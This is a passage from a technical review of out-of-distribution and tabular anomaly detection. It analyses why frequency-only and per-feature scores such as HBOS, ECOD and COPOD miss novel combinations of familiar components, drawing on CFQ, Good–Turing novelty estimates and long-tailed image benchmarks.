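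This calculation gives only a minimum, and the true distance can be much larger. For emerging entities, the signal's AUROC was 0.826, which implies a distance of at least 0.41. The true distance between the counts was 1, because Lee had sorted the two classes by whether the rarer entity fell below a cutoff. The signal lost part of this information by averaging the two entities. An AUROC of 0.5 for one score therefore shows only that this score fails to separate the classes, not that their features match.

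Measuring the distance directly from data is also difficult. Two samples of 1,000 inputs drawn from the same uniform distribution over a million possible pairs of counts would share about one pair, so their measured distance would be close to 1 although the true distance is 0. Grouping counts into wide bins avoids this but can hide real differences within a bin. Lee warns in the revision that a small estimated discrepancy, or a statistical test that finds no difference, does not prove that the distance in the population is small. Lee advises sampling novel and reference triples with identical entity pairs. Where this isn't possible, researchers should report how many triples the matching discarded, how well the groups balance on the joint features, and how much the result changes under other ways of matching.

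### When the counts do match

The counterparts that the bound requires exist when a new process re-pairs familiar components of equal frequency. In the one hundred pairs, for example, $a_1$ and $a_2$ exchanged partners, and all four components had counts of 49. Random re-pairing produces counterparts less reliably. If the new process draws each drug and diagnosis as often as before but combines them at random, each count keeps its distribution. The joint distribution of the two counts stays the same only if they were independent to begin with. When common drugs mostly go with common diagnoses, random re-pairing matches common drugs with rare diagnoses more often than before, so the shift can be detected from the counts.

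Combinations that are new only by chance also tend to have rarer components, so a frequency-only score can detect some of them. In 10,000 records with independently chosen components, two components that each appear 500 times should occur together about 25 times, so they will almost certainly do so at least once. Two components that each appear 50 times should occur together 0.25 times on average, and the chance that they never do is about 78%. The score fails most completely when common components that were previously kept apart, for example by a medical guideline against prescribing two drugs together, start to occur together.

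Frequency-matched counterparts are easy to find when many components have similar counts. If all components are equally frequent, every input has the same list of counts, so a frequency-only score gives every input the same value. Scores that reduce the counts to a single number are also easier to defeat, because only that number, such as the minimum or the mean, has to match. The choice of number matters, since the mean inverse count was at chance on the triples with counts of 10 and 500 but the minimum was not.

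### When they do not

A component that never occurred in training has a count of zero. If every component of every reference input occurred in training at least once, no reference input has a matching count, so a frequency-only score can detect the new component perfectly. However, an input containing such a component is not a novel combination in the sense used here.

Very common components are another exception, because a high count is often unique. In many collections of text, the count of the word at rank $k$ is roughly a constant divided by $k$. If the most frequent word occurs 10,000 times, words of neighbouring rank differ by at least one occurrence down to about rank 100, while thousands of words at the bottom share a count of 1. The count alone is therefore almost enough to identify a word in the top hundred. Suppose that aspirin appears in 30% of a hospital's reference records and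 in none of the shifted ones, and that no other drug has the same count. Then $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.3, and some frequency-only score has an AUROC of at least 0.65.

Long inputs make matching harder still. Suppose that each component is common with probability 0.5 in reference inputs and 0.6 in shifted ones. From one component, the best possible AUROC is 0.55. With 100 independent components per input, simply counting the common ones gives about 0.92. Chakraborty and colleagues use a general form of this result. For $n$ independent samples, the total variation distance is

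$$1 - \exp\big(-nI_c + o(n)\big),$$

where $I_c$, called the Chernoff information, is positive whenever the two distributions differ, and $o(n)$ stands for a term that grows more slowly than $n$. They conclude that a detector can eventually tell an automated social-media account from a human one if it has enough posts, however similar the individual posts are. The words in a sentence are not independent, so the formula does not carry over exactly. But a small mismatch in each count can clearly add up to a large one over a long text.

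Exploiting such a mismatch usually takes examples of the shift, and what a detector learns from one shift may not help with the next. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured this for image classifiers (this is a different Lee). They fitted detectors on the classifier's internal features with the help of some OOD images. They then tested each detector in two ways, on other images from the same OOD dataset and on a dataset that had played no part in the fitting. With a linear detector on the full features, the results were:

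| Reference data | Same OOD dataset | New OOD dataset | Score with nothing fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.808 |

On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse on new datasets than a formula with no fitted constants. Lee and Kang found much less of this inflation when they used the same number of features but the features didn't reveal which class an image was near. Their detectors don't use counts, but a flexible classifier on counts that appears to exceed the bound may likewise have learned which components are more common under one particular shift.

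### CFQ, a benchmark that nearly matches component frequencies

Some test sets for compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, are close to the design Lee recommends. The best known is CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), which Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. It contains 239,357 English questions, each with a matching database query that a model has to produce. If the training data include "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", a suitable test question is "Who produced Inception?"

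Keysers and colleagues generated the questions from a set of 443 rules, so they could record exactly which rules went into each one. They call the individual rules atoms and the ways in which rules combine compounds. If $p_k$ is the share of item $k$ in the training set and $q_k$ its share in the test set, they define

$$D_{\text{atom}} = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{0.5}\, q_k^{0.5}, \qquad D_{\text{compound}} = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{0.1}\, q_k^{0.9}.$$

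Both measures are 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have nothing in common. Because of its small exponent, the second measure depends more on whether a compound occurs in training at all than on whether its frequency matches. A compound that makes up 1% of the test set and only 0.1% of the training set contributes nearly 80% of what a perfect match would.

An algorithm then builds the two sets question by question, keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02 while making compound divergence as high as possible. The three resulting splits have compound divergences of about 0.7. Keysers and colleagues trained three types of neural network on about 96,000 questions each. The networks answered 97.4% to 98.5% of test questions correctly on a random split, but only 14.9% to 18.9% on the new splits. These were 2019 models, and later ones may do better, but the drop shows that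 a model's error rate can rise sharply while the frequencies of the components hardly change.

The match is looser than an atom divergence of 0.02 suggests. By a standard inequality, that divergence corresponds to a total variation distance between 0.02 and 0.20. At 0.20, the bound allows an AUROC of up to 0.68 for a score computed from one randomly chosen atom. CFQ also matches atoms over the whole collection, whereas the bound applies to the list of counts in each question. These lists are long, and their lengths differ between the training and test sets. Training questions are on average 4% to 13% shorter than test questions, and their queries are 16% to 27% shorter. A score that adds up inverse counts would tend to be higher on test questions simply because they contain more atoms. Length does not seem to explain the models' failures, since it accounted for 11% to 22% of the variation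 in accuracy across splits, compared with 81% to 88% for compound divergence. But length could still help an uncertainty score that uses no information about compounds.

Later adaptations of the method vary in how well they would test a frequency-only score. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) extended it to questions not generated from rules, but required only that every atom appear at least once in training, so atom frequencies can still differ between training and test. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) applied it to EK-100, a collection of kitchen videos labelled with 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes, and kept atom divergence below 0.02 with compound divergence above 0.6. Each action has only one verb and one noun, so the lists of counts are short, which makes EK-100 a more promising test of a frequency-only score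 than CFQ.

High compound divergence doesn't always make a test hard. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) found that accuracy rose with compound divergence, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 across three groups of datasets. It attributes this to training sets that cover a broader range of combinations than the test sets, which also increases divergence. Accuracy also rose with atom divergence, so these datasets did not hold component frequencies fixed as CFQ does. The result weakens the case for compound divergence as a general measure of difficulty, but CFQ's splits can still be used to separate frequency from combination.

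### Uncertainty on recombined parts

The obvious experiment is to compute a frequency-only score on CFQ's test questions and on held-out questions from the training distribution, after matching the two groups for length and counts. No one seems to have published this experiment, or results for any other uncertainty score on these splits. The closest studies use related tasks.

One of them concerns models that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning. *Neural-Symbolic Inference for Robust Autoregressive Graph Parsing via Compositional Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) found that the model's uncertainty about parts of the graph helped detect errors, even on out-of-distribution text. This uncertainty comes from the model's predictions for the whole sentence, so it can reflect how words combine. But the study did not match component frequencies, so it cannot show how much of the signal came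 from combinations and how much from rare words.

*Composition Collapse* (2026) controls for a language model's knowledge of the components. It uses questions that require several separate facts, and keeps only those for which the model gives each fact consistently across different wordings and answers each sub-question correctly. Every version tested still failed on more than half of the remaining questions once these required four or five facts, and two failed on all of them at eight, although according to the paper, formatting problems and similar accidents inflate these rates somewhat. A score based only on knowledge of the individual facts would be the same for all remaining questions with a given number of facts, so by the corollary its AUROC for separating failures from successes among them would be exactly 1/2.

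The closest test for images is in Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They used an image generator to create familiar objects with a part in an impossible position, such as a cup with its handle inside. Most existing detectors they tried had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60 on these images, even though those detectors use learned features of the whole image rather than counts. Liu and colleagues' method, which locates an object's parts and checks whether their arrangement resembles one in the training images, reached 0.94.

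Some of that gain may come from something other than arrangement. A faster version of the method, which compares the image with the names of the expected parts but doesn't check their positions, reached 0.81. Either the features of the whole image already reflect some of the arrangement, or the generated parts themselves look slightly unusual. On a second test, built by regrouping real ImageNet classes that have similar parts, the full method reached only 0.75, against 0.70 for the best existing detector.

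## Whether an unseen combination is a distribution shift

A list of the combinations that occurred in training identifies every novel combination, which component counts often cannot do. However, the list would detect distribution shift only if most novel combinations came from changed processes. Many come from the same process as the training data and are new simply because the training data are finite.

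### Four properties that can occur separately

An input can be rare, be a novel combination, come from a changed process, or be one the model gets wrong. These properties often occur together, but each can occur without the other three. A clinic where a model recommends a drug dose from a patient's record can serve as an example.

Suppose a patient with an uncommon disease takes the standard drug for it, as two patients in the training data did, and the model recommends the right dose. This input is rare, but it is neither a distribution shift nor a model error. The model can also make errors on inputs that are neither rare nor shifted. For example, if two patients have identical, common records but need different doses for a reason the records don't include, the model must be wrong about at least one of them.

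Now suppose the clinic takes over the patients of a neighbouring practice. One of them has high blood pressure and takes a common drug for it, like hundreds of patients in the training data, and the model gets the dose right. The process that generates the data has changed, but no detector could identify the change from this patient's record, because earlier patients had identical records.

A combination can be novel without being rare only if the training set is small. Suppose the record includes the day and month of birth, and the training data cover 365 patients. If all 365 birthdays are equally likely, about 134 of them will be missing from the data. The next patient may have been born on 14 March, a date missing from the data even though March and the 14th each appear separately. No birthday is rarer than any other, the clinic hasn't changed, and the birthday makes no difference to the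 dose.

A large training set rarely misses a common combination by chance. A combination with 1% probability has about one chance in 23,000 of being absent from 1,000 independent records. As long as the process generating the data stays the same, combinations missing from a large training set are therefore nearly always individually rare, although together they can make up a large share of the inputs.

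A model's accuracy on a novel combination depends on whether it can work out the answer from other things it has learned. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) distinguishes between systematic facts, which follow from rules, and arbitrary facts, which a model has to have encountered. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the inequality 2.345754 < 8.754 and the publication year of *The Shining*. A language model has probably never seen that inequality but can still get it right, whereas it can't work out the year from a rule.

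### Novel combinations in ordinary data

Abbasi, Patterson and Farooq (2026), in *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes*, measured how many combinations a small sample misses. They used a 2018 travel survey of Montreal that describes 162,588 people by seven attributes, such as age group, household size and employment status. A 1% sample contained only 14.7% of the combinations in the full survey. These were the common ones and covered 78.2% of the people, so the other 21.8% had a combination that the sample lacked. (The paper puts this remainder at 11.8%, apparently a slip.)

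Nearly all of these are novel combinations in the strict sense. Even the least common category of any attribute applies to 2.27% of respondents, or about 37 people in the sample, so the components were all familiar. The people outside the sample answered the same survey in the same year, so the distribution had not shifted. An alarm on every new combination would still have flagged more than a fifth of those people.

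Statisticians call a valid combination that is missing from a sample by chance a sampling zero, and an impossible one, such as a child with a driver's licence, a structural zero. Both have a count of zero, so we cannot tell an unusual person from a data-entry error by counting. Abbasi and colleagues treat a combination as impossible if it occurs nowhere in the full survey. But the survey covers only about 4% of the region's population, so some of the combinations they rule out probably belong to real people.

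### Estimating how many future inputs will be new

Usually nobody has a full population for comparison, but the training data alone give a good estimate of how often new combinations will turn up. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts how Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out the method at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, and how geneticists now use similar estimates to decide how many more genomes to sequence.

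Let $f_1$ be the number of combinations that occurred exactly once among $n$ training observations. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation is new is

$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

We can see why this works by setting aside each training observation in turn. An observation's combination is new relative to the other $n-1$ observations exactly when it occurred only once, so the share of observations with new combinations is $f_1/n$.

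The same reasoning gives an exact result. A combination with probability $p_i$ occurs exactly once with probability $n p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, so adding up over all combinations and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}.$$

The right side is the expected probability of everything still unseen after $n-1$ observations, so on average the estimate is exactly right for a training set with one fewer observation.

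With 30 singletons in 100 observations, about 30% of future inputs from the same process will be new. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case expected squared error of this estimate is between $0.6080/n$ and $0.6179/n$ for $n$ observations. The typical error is therefore up to 8 percentage points for 100 observations and 0.8 points for 10,000.

These guarantees assume that observations are independent, which is seldom true of real data. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, checked the estimate on text. It counted which tokens (words or pieces of words) followed each context in 49.7 million tokens of training text, then measured how often new continuations appeared at 49.1 million positions in held-out text. The estimate closely tracked how the rate of new continuations varied with the frequency of the context, but it was too low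 overall. One plausible reason is that a phrase new to the collection often appears several times in the same document, so it never counts as a singleton.

### How often a novelty alarm is right

Suppose that 10% of the inputs a system receives come from a changed process and that all of these are new combinations. Of the other 90%, about 30% are new as well, by the Good–Turing estimate. Out of 100 inputs, an alarm on every new combination therefore catches all 10 shifted inputs and also flags 27 ordinary ones. The share of alarms that are right is

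$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.30} \approx 0.27.$$

If only 1% of inputs are shifted, the share of alarms that are right falls to about 3%. The share also falls if some shifted inputs repeat familiar combinations, as the patient with high blood pressure does. If 10% of inputs are shifted but only half of those are new combinations, about 16% of alarms are right.

The same alarm has an AUROC of 0.85, because a shifted input scores higher than an ordinary one 70% of the time and ties with it 30% of the time. An alarm can therefore have an AUROC that looks respectable in a benchmark and still produce nearly three false alarms for every true one.

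An unseen combination is still evidence of shift. In the main example, it raises the probability of shift from 10% to 27%. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often unseen combinations occur among shifted inputs than among ordinary ones, which in this example is 100% against 30%. We can estimate the rate among ordinary inputs from the training data, but not the rate among shifted inputs, because that depends on what changes.

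A whole batch of inputs is easier to judge than a single one. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 training observations are singletons, so the Good–Turing estimate is that 30% of later inputs will be new, but 37% of the next 1,000 are. Sampling error is typically below 2 percentage points, so an excess of 7 points is good evidence that the process has changed, though it doesn't reveal which inputs are responsible. However, *Forking* also found more novelty in its held-out text than the Good–Turing estimate predicted, so it is safer to compare the batch with held-out data from before any suspected change.

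### A label that coverage satisfies by construction

In the second version of the original preprint, Lee labelled about a quarter of the FB15k-237 test triples as novel contexts and treated them as shifted inputs. But the training and test triples of this undated benchmark come from the same collection of facts, and nothing suggests that a different process produced the novel contexts.

Sparse data are enough to explain unseen combinations. The graph's entities and relations form about 3.4 million pairs, of which fewer than 5% occur in training. Most of the others make no sense, such as a film with a birthplace, but many are sampling zeros, which are possible pairs that happen to be missing from the training data. In the revision, Lee tracks coverage separately for the head and tail roles and reports that, in one set of held-out queries, 39% of those on FB15k-237 and 61% of those on WN18RR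 started from an entity that had never been the head of the queried relation in training. All of these queries come from recorded facts.

The two versions of coverage can give different results for the same triple. Suppose the training data contain (Marie Curie, married to, Pierre Curie) and no other marriages. The reversed triple, (Pierre Curie, married to, Marie Curie), has full coverage if roles don't matter. If roles do matter, both entities are in a new role, so the triple is a novel combination even though it states the same fact.

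Coverage had an AUROC of 1.000 on the novel contexts. Lee's coverage score is the number of entities in a triple that never occurred with its relation, and that number also separated the two classes, since it was 0 for reference triples and 1 or 2 for novel contexts. The score would reach 1.000 on any graph, even one with randomly chosen triples. Lee acknowledges in the revision that such a test can check whether the code works but is not evidence that coverage predicts anything useful.

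A test of shift detection needs a label that doesn't depend on coverage, such as the date of an event. Lee's second version reports an AUROC of 0.824 for coverage on ICEWS14, a graph of dated political events. But the results table that Lee cites for this number does not include ICEWS14, and in that table 0.824 is the value for a different score on YAGO3-10.

The ICEWS14 test set is also odd. Lee divides its shifted triples into roughly 61% novel contexts and 39% emerging entities, which leaves no future events that repeat a familiar combination, even though political events between the same countries often recur. It seems that coverage and frequency, not just the date, again determined which triples counted as shifted.

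### Why log-scaled counts scored 0.59

Lee also replaced the yes-or-no record with measures of how often each entity had occurred with the relation. On the same label, log-scaled counts had an AUROC of only 0.59, and TF-IDF, a text-search weighting that discounts items found almost everywhere, had 0.56. Lee concluded that explicit frequency counts were "actively harmful" to detection.

Counts carry at least as much information as coverage, because the coverage entry is "no" when the count is 0 and "yes" otherwise. A detector with the counts can therefore always match one that uses coverage by checking only whether each count is zero.

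The loss must come from how the scores used the counts. Suppose a score adds up $\log(1+n)$ for the two entities, where $n$ is the number of times the entity occurred with the relation, and treats a low total as uncertain:

| Triple | Counts with the relation | Entities without coverage | Sum of $\log(1+n)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 0 and 500 | 1 | 6.2 |
| Reference | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1.4 |

Coverage correctly ranks the novel triple as more uncertain. The sum ranks the reference triple as more uncertain, because the novel triple's entity counts of 500 and 0 add up to more than the reference triple's counts. Using the smaller of the two counts instead gives every novel triple a value of 0 and every reference triple at least 1, so the AUROC is 1 again.

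In the revision, Lee accepts the general point that a yes-or-no indicator adds no information once a model has the count. In the new experiments, which concern prediction errors, Lee gave the counts to a model built from decision trees, and adding the indicators changed none of its scores. Such a model can already separate a count of 0 from a count of 1 or more. A linear model cannot do this as easily, and the indicator sometimes helped it.

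### False alarms on rare classes

A detector that responds to scarcity makes the opposite mistake and flags legitimate inputs because they are rare. In Lee's original error analysis, the combined score CAGP wrongly flagged 1,733 of 20,000 genuine triples. Tail entities in the flagged triples averaged 183 connections, compared with 583 in the genuine triples it accepted, and the flagged triples' relations were less than half as frequent.

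Most research on this mistake concerns image classifiers with long-tailed training data, in which a few classes have most of the images. In an early study, *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained six existing detection methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes of equal size. They then repeated the training on a version in which the largest class, airplanes, had 100 times as many images as the smallest, trucks.

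AUROC fell for all six methods, by 0.04 to 0.14. It fell from 0.86 to 0.72 for the simplest method, which uses the probability of the predicted class, and from 0.97 to 0.90 for Outlier Exposure, which also trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images. In the network's internal features, rare classes such as ships and horses overlapped heavily with the OOD images, while airplanes remained well separated. Wang and colleagues suggest that a class with few training examples tends to get low-confidence predictions, as OOD images do.

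The comparison may overstate the effect of imbalance, because the long-tailed version has only about a quarter as many images in total. The overlap in the features still suggests that the rare classes are the main problem. None of these methods counts examples, so a score can depend on frequency without being designed to.

The remedy that Wang and colleagues proposed, training the network to push rare-class images away from outliers, improved the false positive rate by only 0.7% to 1.5%. Later methods report larger gains. Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, connect each image to similar ones in a graph, so that a rare-class image can borrow information from its neighbours. Compared with earlier methods, they report:

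| Training data | Improvement in false positive rate | Improvement in rare-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | 12.55% | 10.64% |
| Long-tailed CIFAR-100 | 8.51% | 12.95% |

Some of this probably comes from starting with a network already trained on a large and varied image collection. Such a network can have already learned to recognize features of a class that is rare in the long-tailed data. A frequency score based on counts from only the last stage of training may therefore be a poor measure of what the model has learned.

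Their test sets have equal numbers of images per class, which makes false alarms on rare classes visible. Trucks make up 10% of the test images but only about 0.4% of the long-tailed training images. If the reference inputs followed the training proportions, flagging every truck would lower the AUROC by at most 0.004.

In medicine, a rare class may be a rare disease. Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026), in *MARVEL*, criticise earlier methods for "confusing true distributional uncertainty with data scarcity". They use three classifiers, one favouring common classes, one favouring rare classes and one favouring neither, and add a separate component trained only to recognise outliers. Their out-of-distribution images include diseases left out of training, blurred or damaged images, and images from other devices, such as smartphone photographs of skin lesions when the model was trained on images from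 a dermatologist's magnifying instrument.

Anudeep and Sundaresan report average reductions in FPR95 of 8.45% for retinal images, 13.02% for skin lesions and 36.90% for colorectal tissue. They treat in-distribution images as the positives, so FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution images. The false alarm rate, which is the share of in-distribution images flagged as OOD, is therefore fixed at 5%, regardless of which images are flagged. If a rare disease accounts for 5% of the in-distribution test images, a detector could flag every image of it and still achieve a perfect FPR95. Reporting the false alarm rate for each class would reveal this.

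### When it makes sense to flag rare inputs

A system meant to avoid mistakes should often flag rare inputs even when the distribution has not shifted. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 93% to 72% when it was trained on long-tailed data. Anudeep and Sundaresan want their detector to pass unfamiliar cases to clinicians, who may well do better than the model on rare diseases too.

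Whether this is worthwhile depends on the model's error rate and not on rarity itself. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is wrong about an input, $q$ the probability that a human reviewer is wrong, $L$ the cost of an error and $c$ the cost of a review. Passing the input to the reviewer pays off when

$$(p-q)\,L > c.$$

If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, a review is worth doing only when the reviewer's error rate is at least 5 percentage points lower than the model's. A rare disease easily meets this condition if the model misdiagnoses it 30% of the time and a specialist misdiagnoses it 10% of the time. A disease with one standard treatment does not meet it, however rare the disease is, if the model is wrong only 2% of the time. Cases where the reviewer is as likely to be wrong as the model don't meet it either.

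The reply also works if the detector is supposed to find rare inputs. Wang and colleagues mention a medical imaging study by Roy and others that treated all the rare classes as OOD.

Treating every unseen combination as a distribution shift does not work if the operator wants to know whether the process has changed, for instance because a new scanner might have made the model unreliable. Rare patients were already arriving before the scanner was installed, so alarms about them are no reason to suspect the scanner.

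Flagging rare inputs can also use up the time needed to find novel combinations of common components. If a batch contains 100 novel pairs and 900 reference inputs from the example of one hundred pairs, about 18 of the reference inputs will be the rare pair. These get the highest score, so a reviewer with time for 18 cases would see none of the novel pairs.

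## Outlier detectors that examine each feature separately

Outlier detectors for ordinary tables of data look for rows that don't fit with the rest, such as fraudulent payments or faulty sensor readings. Several popular ones examine one column at a time. HBOS, short for histogram-based outlier score, draws a histogram of each feature over the training rows. To score a new row, it finds the bar that each value falls into and computes

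$$\text{HBOS}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \log\frac{1}{p_j(x_j)},$$

where $p_j(x_j)$ is the share of training rows in that bar for feature $j$. If we take the bars as components, HBOS is exactly a frequency-only score, so the total-variation bound applies to it directly.

We can write down what the sum leaves out. When the features have continuous distributions, the probability density of a whole row splits into two parts:

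$$f(x_1,\dots,x_d) = \prod_{j=1}^{d} f_j(x_j)\;\cdot\; c\big(F_1(x_1),\dots,F_d(x_d)\big).$$

Here $f_j$ is the density of feature $j$ alone, and $F_j(x_j)$ is the probability of a value no higher than $x_j$. The copula density $c$ fully describes how the features depend on each other. It equals 1 everywhere if they are independent and falls below 1 for combinations that are rarer than independence would imply. If we take the negative logarithm of both sides, the feature densities give the HBOS sum, apart from a constant for the width of the bars, and the copula density gives an extra term, $-\log c$. HBOS omits this term, which is the only one that changes when the relation between familiar values breaks.

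### Tail probabilities, with and without a copula

ECOD, a newer detector, uses tail probabilities instead of histogram bars. For each feature, it computes the share of training rows with a value at least as low as the new one, or at least as high, then adds up the negative logarithms of these shares across features. A value that only 1% of training rows match or exceed contributes about 4.6.

ECOD uses more than frequency, because it can score a low value differently from an equally common high one. But it models each column separately, as HBOS does. Shuffling each column of the training table independently would destroy the relations between features, yet ECOD and HBOS would give every new row the same score as before.

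The name of a third detector suggests that it avoids this problem. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *COPOD*, short for copula-based outlier detection, start from a quantity that does depend on relations, the share of training rows that are no higher than the new row in every feature at once. With many features, hardly any training row meets all the conditions, and the share shrinks towards zero. They therefore replace it with a product of single-feature shares:

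$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{d}\mathbb{1}[x_{ij}\le x_j] \;\approx\; \prod_{j=1}^{d}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[x_{ij}\le x_j].$$

The two sides agree if the features are independent, but can differ widely if they are not. This step removes all information about dependence. COPOD's final score is the largest of three sums of negative logarithms, one using the left tails, one using the right tails, and one using whichever tail is longer for each feature. COPOD therefore has the same limit as ECOD, and shuffling the columns would not change its scores either. In *ADBench*, a comparison of 30 detectors, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) also class all three as methods that treat each feature independently, and say this is why they run so fast.

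### A car with a large engine and low fuel consumption

Suppose we divide 100 cars into five equal groups by engine size and five equal groups by fuel consumption, with 1 the lowest. In the training data, the two group numbers always agree, so larger engines use more fuel. A new record then lists a car with the largest engine size and the lowest consumption, (5, 1), perhaps because of a typing error. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

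| Engine group, consumption group | Cars in training | HBOS | COPOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (5, 5) | 20 each | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| (2, 2) and (4, 4) | 20 each | 3.22 | 1.83 |
| (3, 3) | 20 | 3.22 | 1.02 |
| (5, 1) | 0 | 3.22 | 1.61 |

Every bar contains 20 cars, so HBOS gives all possible records the same score and has an AUROC of 0.5. For COPOD, one of the new car's tail shares is 1 and the other is 0.2 whichever side we use, so its score is $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$. Only the medium cars score lower, so COPOD's AUROC is 0.2, worse than that of HBOS. COPOD gives its highest scores to the smallest and largest ordinary cars, because the sums are largest when all the features are extreme in the same direction.

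Now suppose we record the same information in miles per gallon. This reverses the order of the second column, so ordinary cars become (1, 5), (2, 4) and so on, and the new car becomes (5, 5). Its COPOD score doubles to 3.22, while no ordinary car now scores above 1.61, so the AUROC rises to 1. COPOD has not learned how engines relate to fuel use in either case. It gives higher scores to points that are extreme in the same direction on both features, and the new car is such a point only when we use miles per gallon.

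Much of COPOD's poor performance here comes from replacing the joint share with a product. If it had kept the joint share in the original units, the new car would have tied with the smallest and largest ordinary cars and scored above the rest, for an AUROC of 0.8.

*LLM as an Algorithmist* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a different weakness. It groups ECOD with density-based detectors, which can miss anomalies hidden inside dense clusters of normal rows. The car at (5, 1) is instead in an empty part of the table. Even a crude estimate of the joint density would expose it, but ECOD does not estimate joint density.

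### Anomalies with only the dependence removed

A controlled test needs anomalies whose values are ordinary in each column but unrelated across columns. Steinbuss and Böhm (2020), in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data*, generate them from 19 real tables. They estimate a smooth distribution for each feature and fit a vine copula, which models the dependence among many features by combining two-feature models. They draw normal rows from the complete model, and for the anomalies they keep the single-feature distributions but make the features independent. They call these anomalies dependency outliers, and Han and colleagues call them dependency anomalies.

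In this design, normal and anomalous rows have identical single-feature distributions, so samples from them differ only by chance. Both sets of rows are generated, and neither necessarily matches the real table exactly, because Steinbuss and Böhm add a little noise to the values before fitting and leave out columns with fewer than ten distinct values. Han and colleagues follow the same procedure but describe it more briefly.

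These anomalies closely resemble the novel combinations in earlier sections, but they match the components one at a time, not jointly. The HBOS score is a sum of one term per column, so its average depends only on the separate columns and is the same for anomalies and ordinary inputs. The spread of the scores can still differ, so the AUROC need not be exactly 0.5. In the car example, if we draw the two group numbers of each anomaly independently, HBOS stays at 0.5 and COPOD gets 0.42 in the original units. No detector could exceed 0.9, because a fifth of the anomalies would have matching group numbers by chance and look just like ordinary cars.

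Steinbuss and Böhm tested several detectors on dependency outliers, but none of the per-feature ones. The best was the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density of rows around a given row with the density around its neighbours. It did best with a neighbourhood of five rows. With 100 neighbours, LOF scored about the same as random guessing, as did a detector based on distances to the nearest neighbours.

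Neighbourhood size probably matters because related features confine normal rows to a thin band. A row just off the band is much farther from its five nearest neighbours than a normal row is, but its distance to its hundredth-nearest neighbour is typical. Isolation forest, which separates rows by repeated random splits on single features, also scored close to zero, even though successive splits can involve different features. A detector that can combine features may therefore still miss these anomalies.

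Han and colleagues compared 14 unsupervised detectors, including HBOS, ECOD and COPOD, on four types of generated anomaly based on 47 tables:

| Type | How the anomalies differ from normal rows | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Spread more widely around the same clusters | LOF |
| Global | Scattered evenly over a slightly extended range | Nearest neighbours |
| Dependency | No relation between features | Nearest neighbours, with LOF second |
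| Clustered | Grouped around a centre moved far from the normal one | One-class SVM, which draws a boundary around the data |

The two detectors that rank highest on dependency anomalies both measure distances between whole rows. This is expected if per-feature scores cannot detect dependence between features, although a ranking does not show how close to chance the per-feature detectors came. The other three anomaly types all change the values within single columns, which per-feature detectors can in principle detect.

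More recent models can detect dependency anomalies almost perfectly. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) generated such anomalies from a table of satellite measurements and tested seven neural-network detectors, all of which had an AUROC of at least 0.996. The test covers only one table, which may be an easy one, but it confirms that the rows contain the information needed to detect these anomalies.

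Removing all dependence between features is only one way to break their relation. Steinbuss and Böhm point out that anomalies could instead follow any of infinitely many other relations. A detector that does well on anomalies with independent features might do worse on these.

Any monitoring system that tests each column separately for drift, meaning a change in the data after deployment, will miss the same construction. Even if every new row were a dependency anomaly, each column would keep its old distribution. Tests with a 5% false alarm rate would still raise alarms 5% of the time, no matter how many rows arrived.

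### Average results on real tables

Kim and colleagues also compared 14 detectors on the 47 real tables in ADBench. They trained each detector on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half together with all the anomalies. A normalizing flow had the highest average AUROC, at 0.86, compared with 0.82 for LOF, 0.75 for COPOD and 0.74 for ECOD. A normalizing flow is a neural network that converts rows into a simple bell-shaped distribution through reversible steps, which let it compute a likelihood for the whole row that accounts for how its features depend on each other. Flows sometimes assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, but on these tables the flow's AUROC fell below 0.5 only once.

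The gap of 0.12 between the flow and ECOD doesn't isolate the effect of modelling dependence, because the two methods also measure different things. ECOD measures how far out a value is, while a flow measures how dense the data are around it. HBOS would have been a better comparison, because it is a likelihood score that assumes independence, but Kim and colleagues left it out. They also chose the flow's settings to maximise its average on these same tables, whereas ECOD has no settings to choose. Tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, though, since choosing the best settings for each table separately raised the flow's average by only about 0.01.

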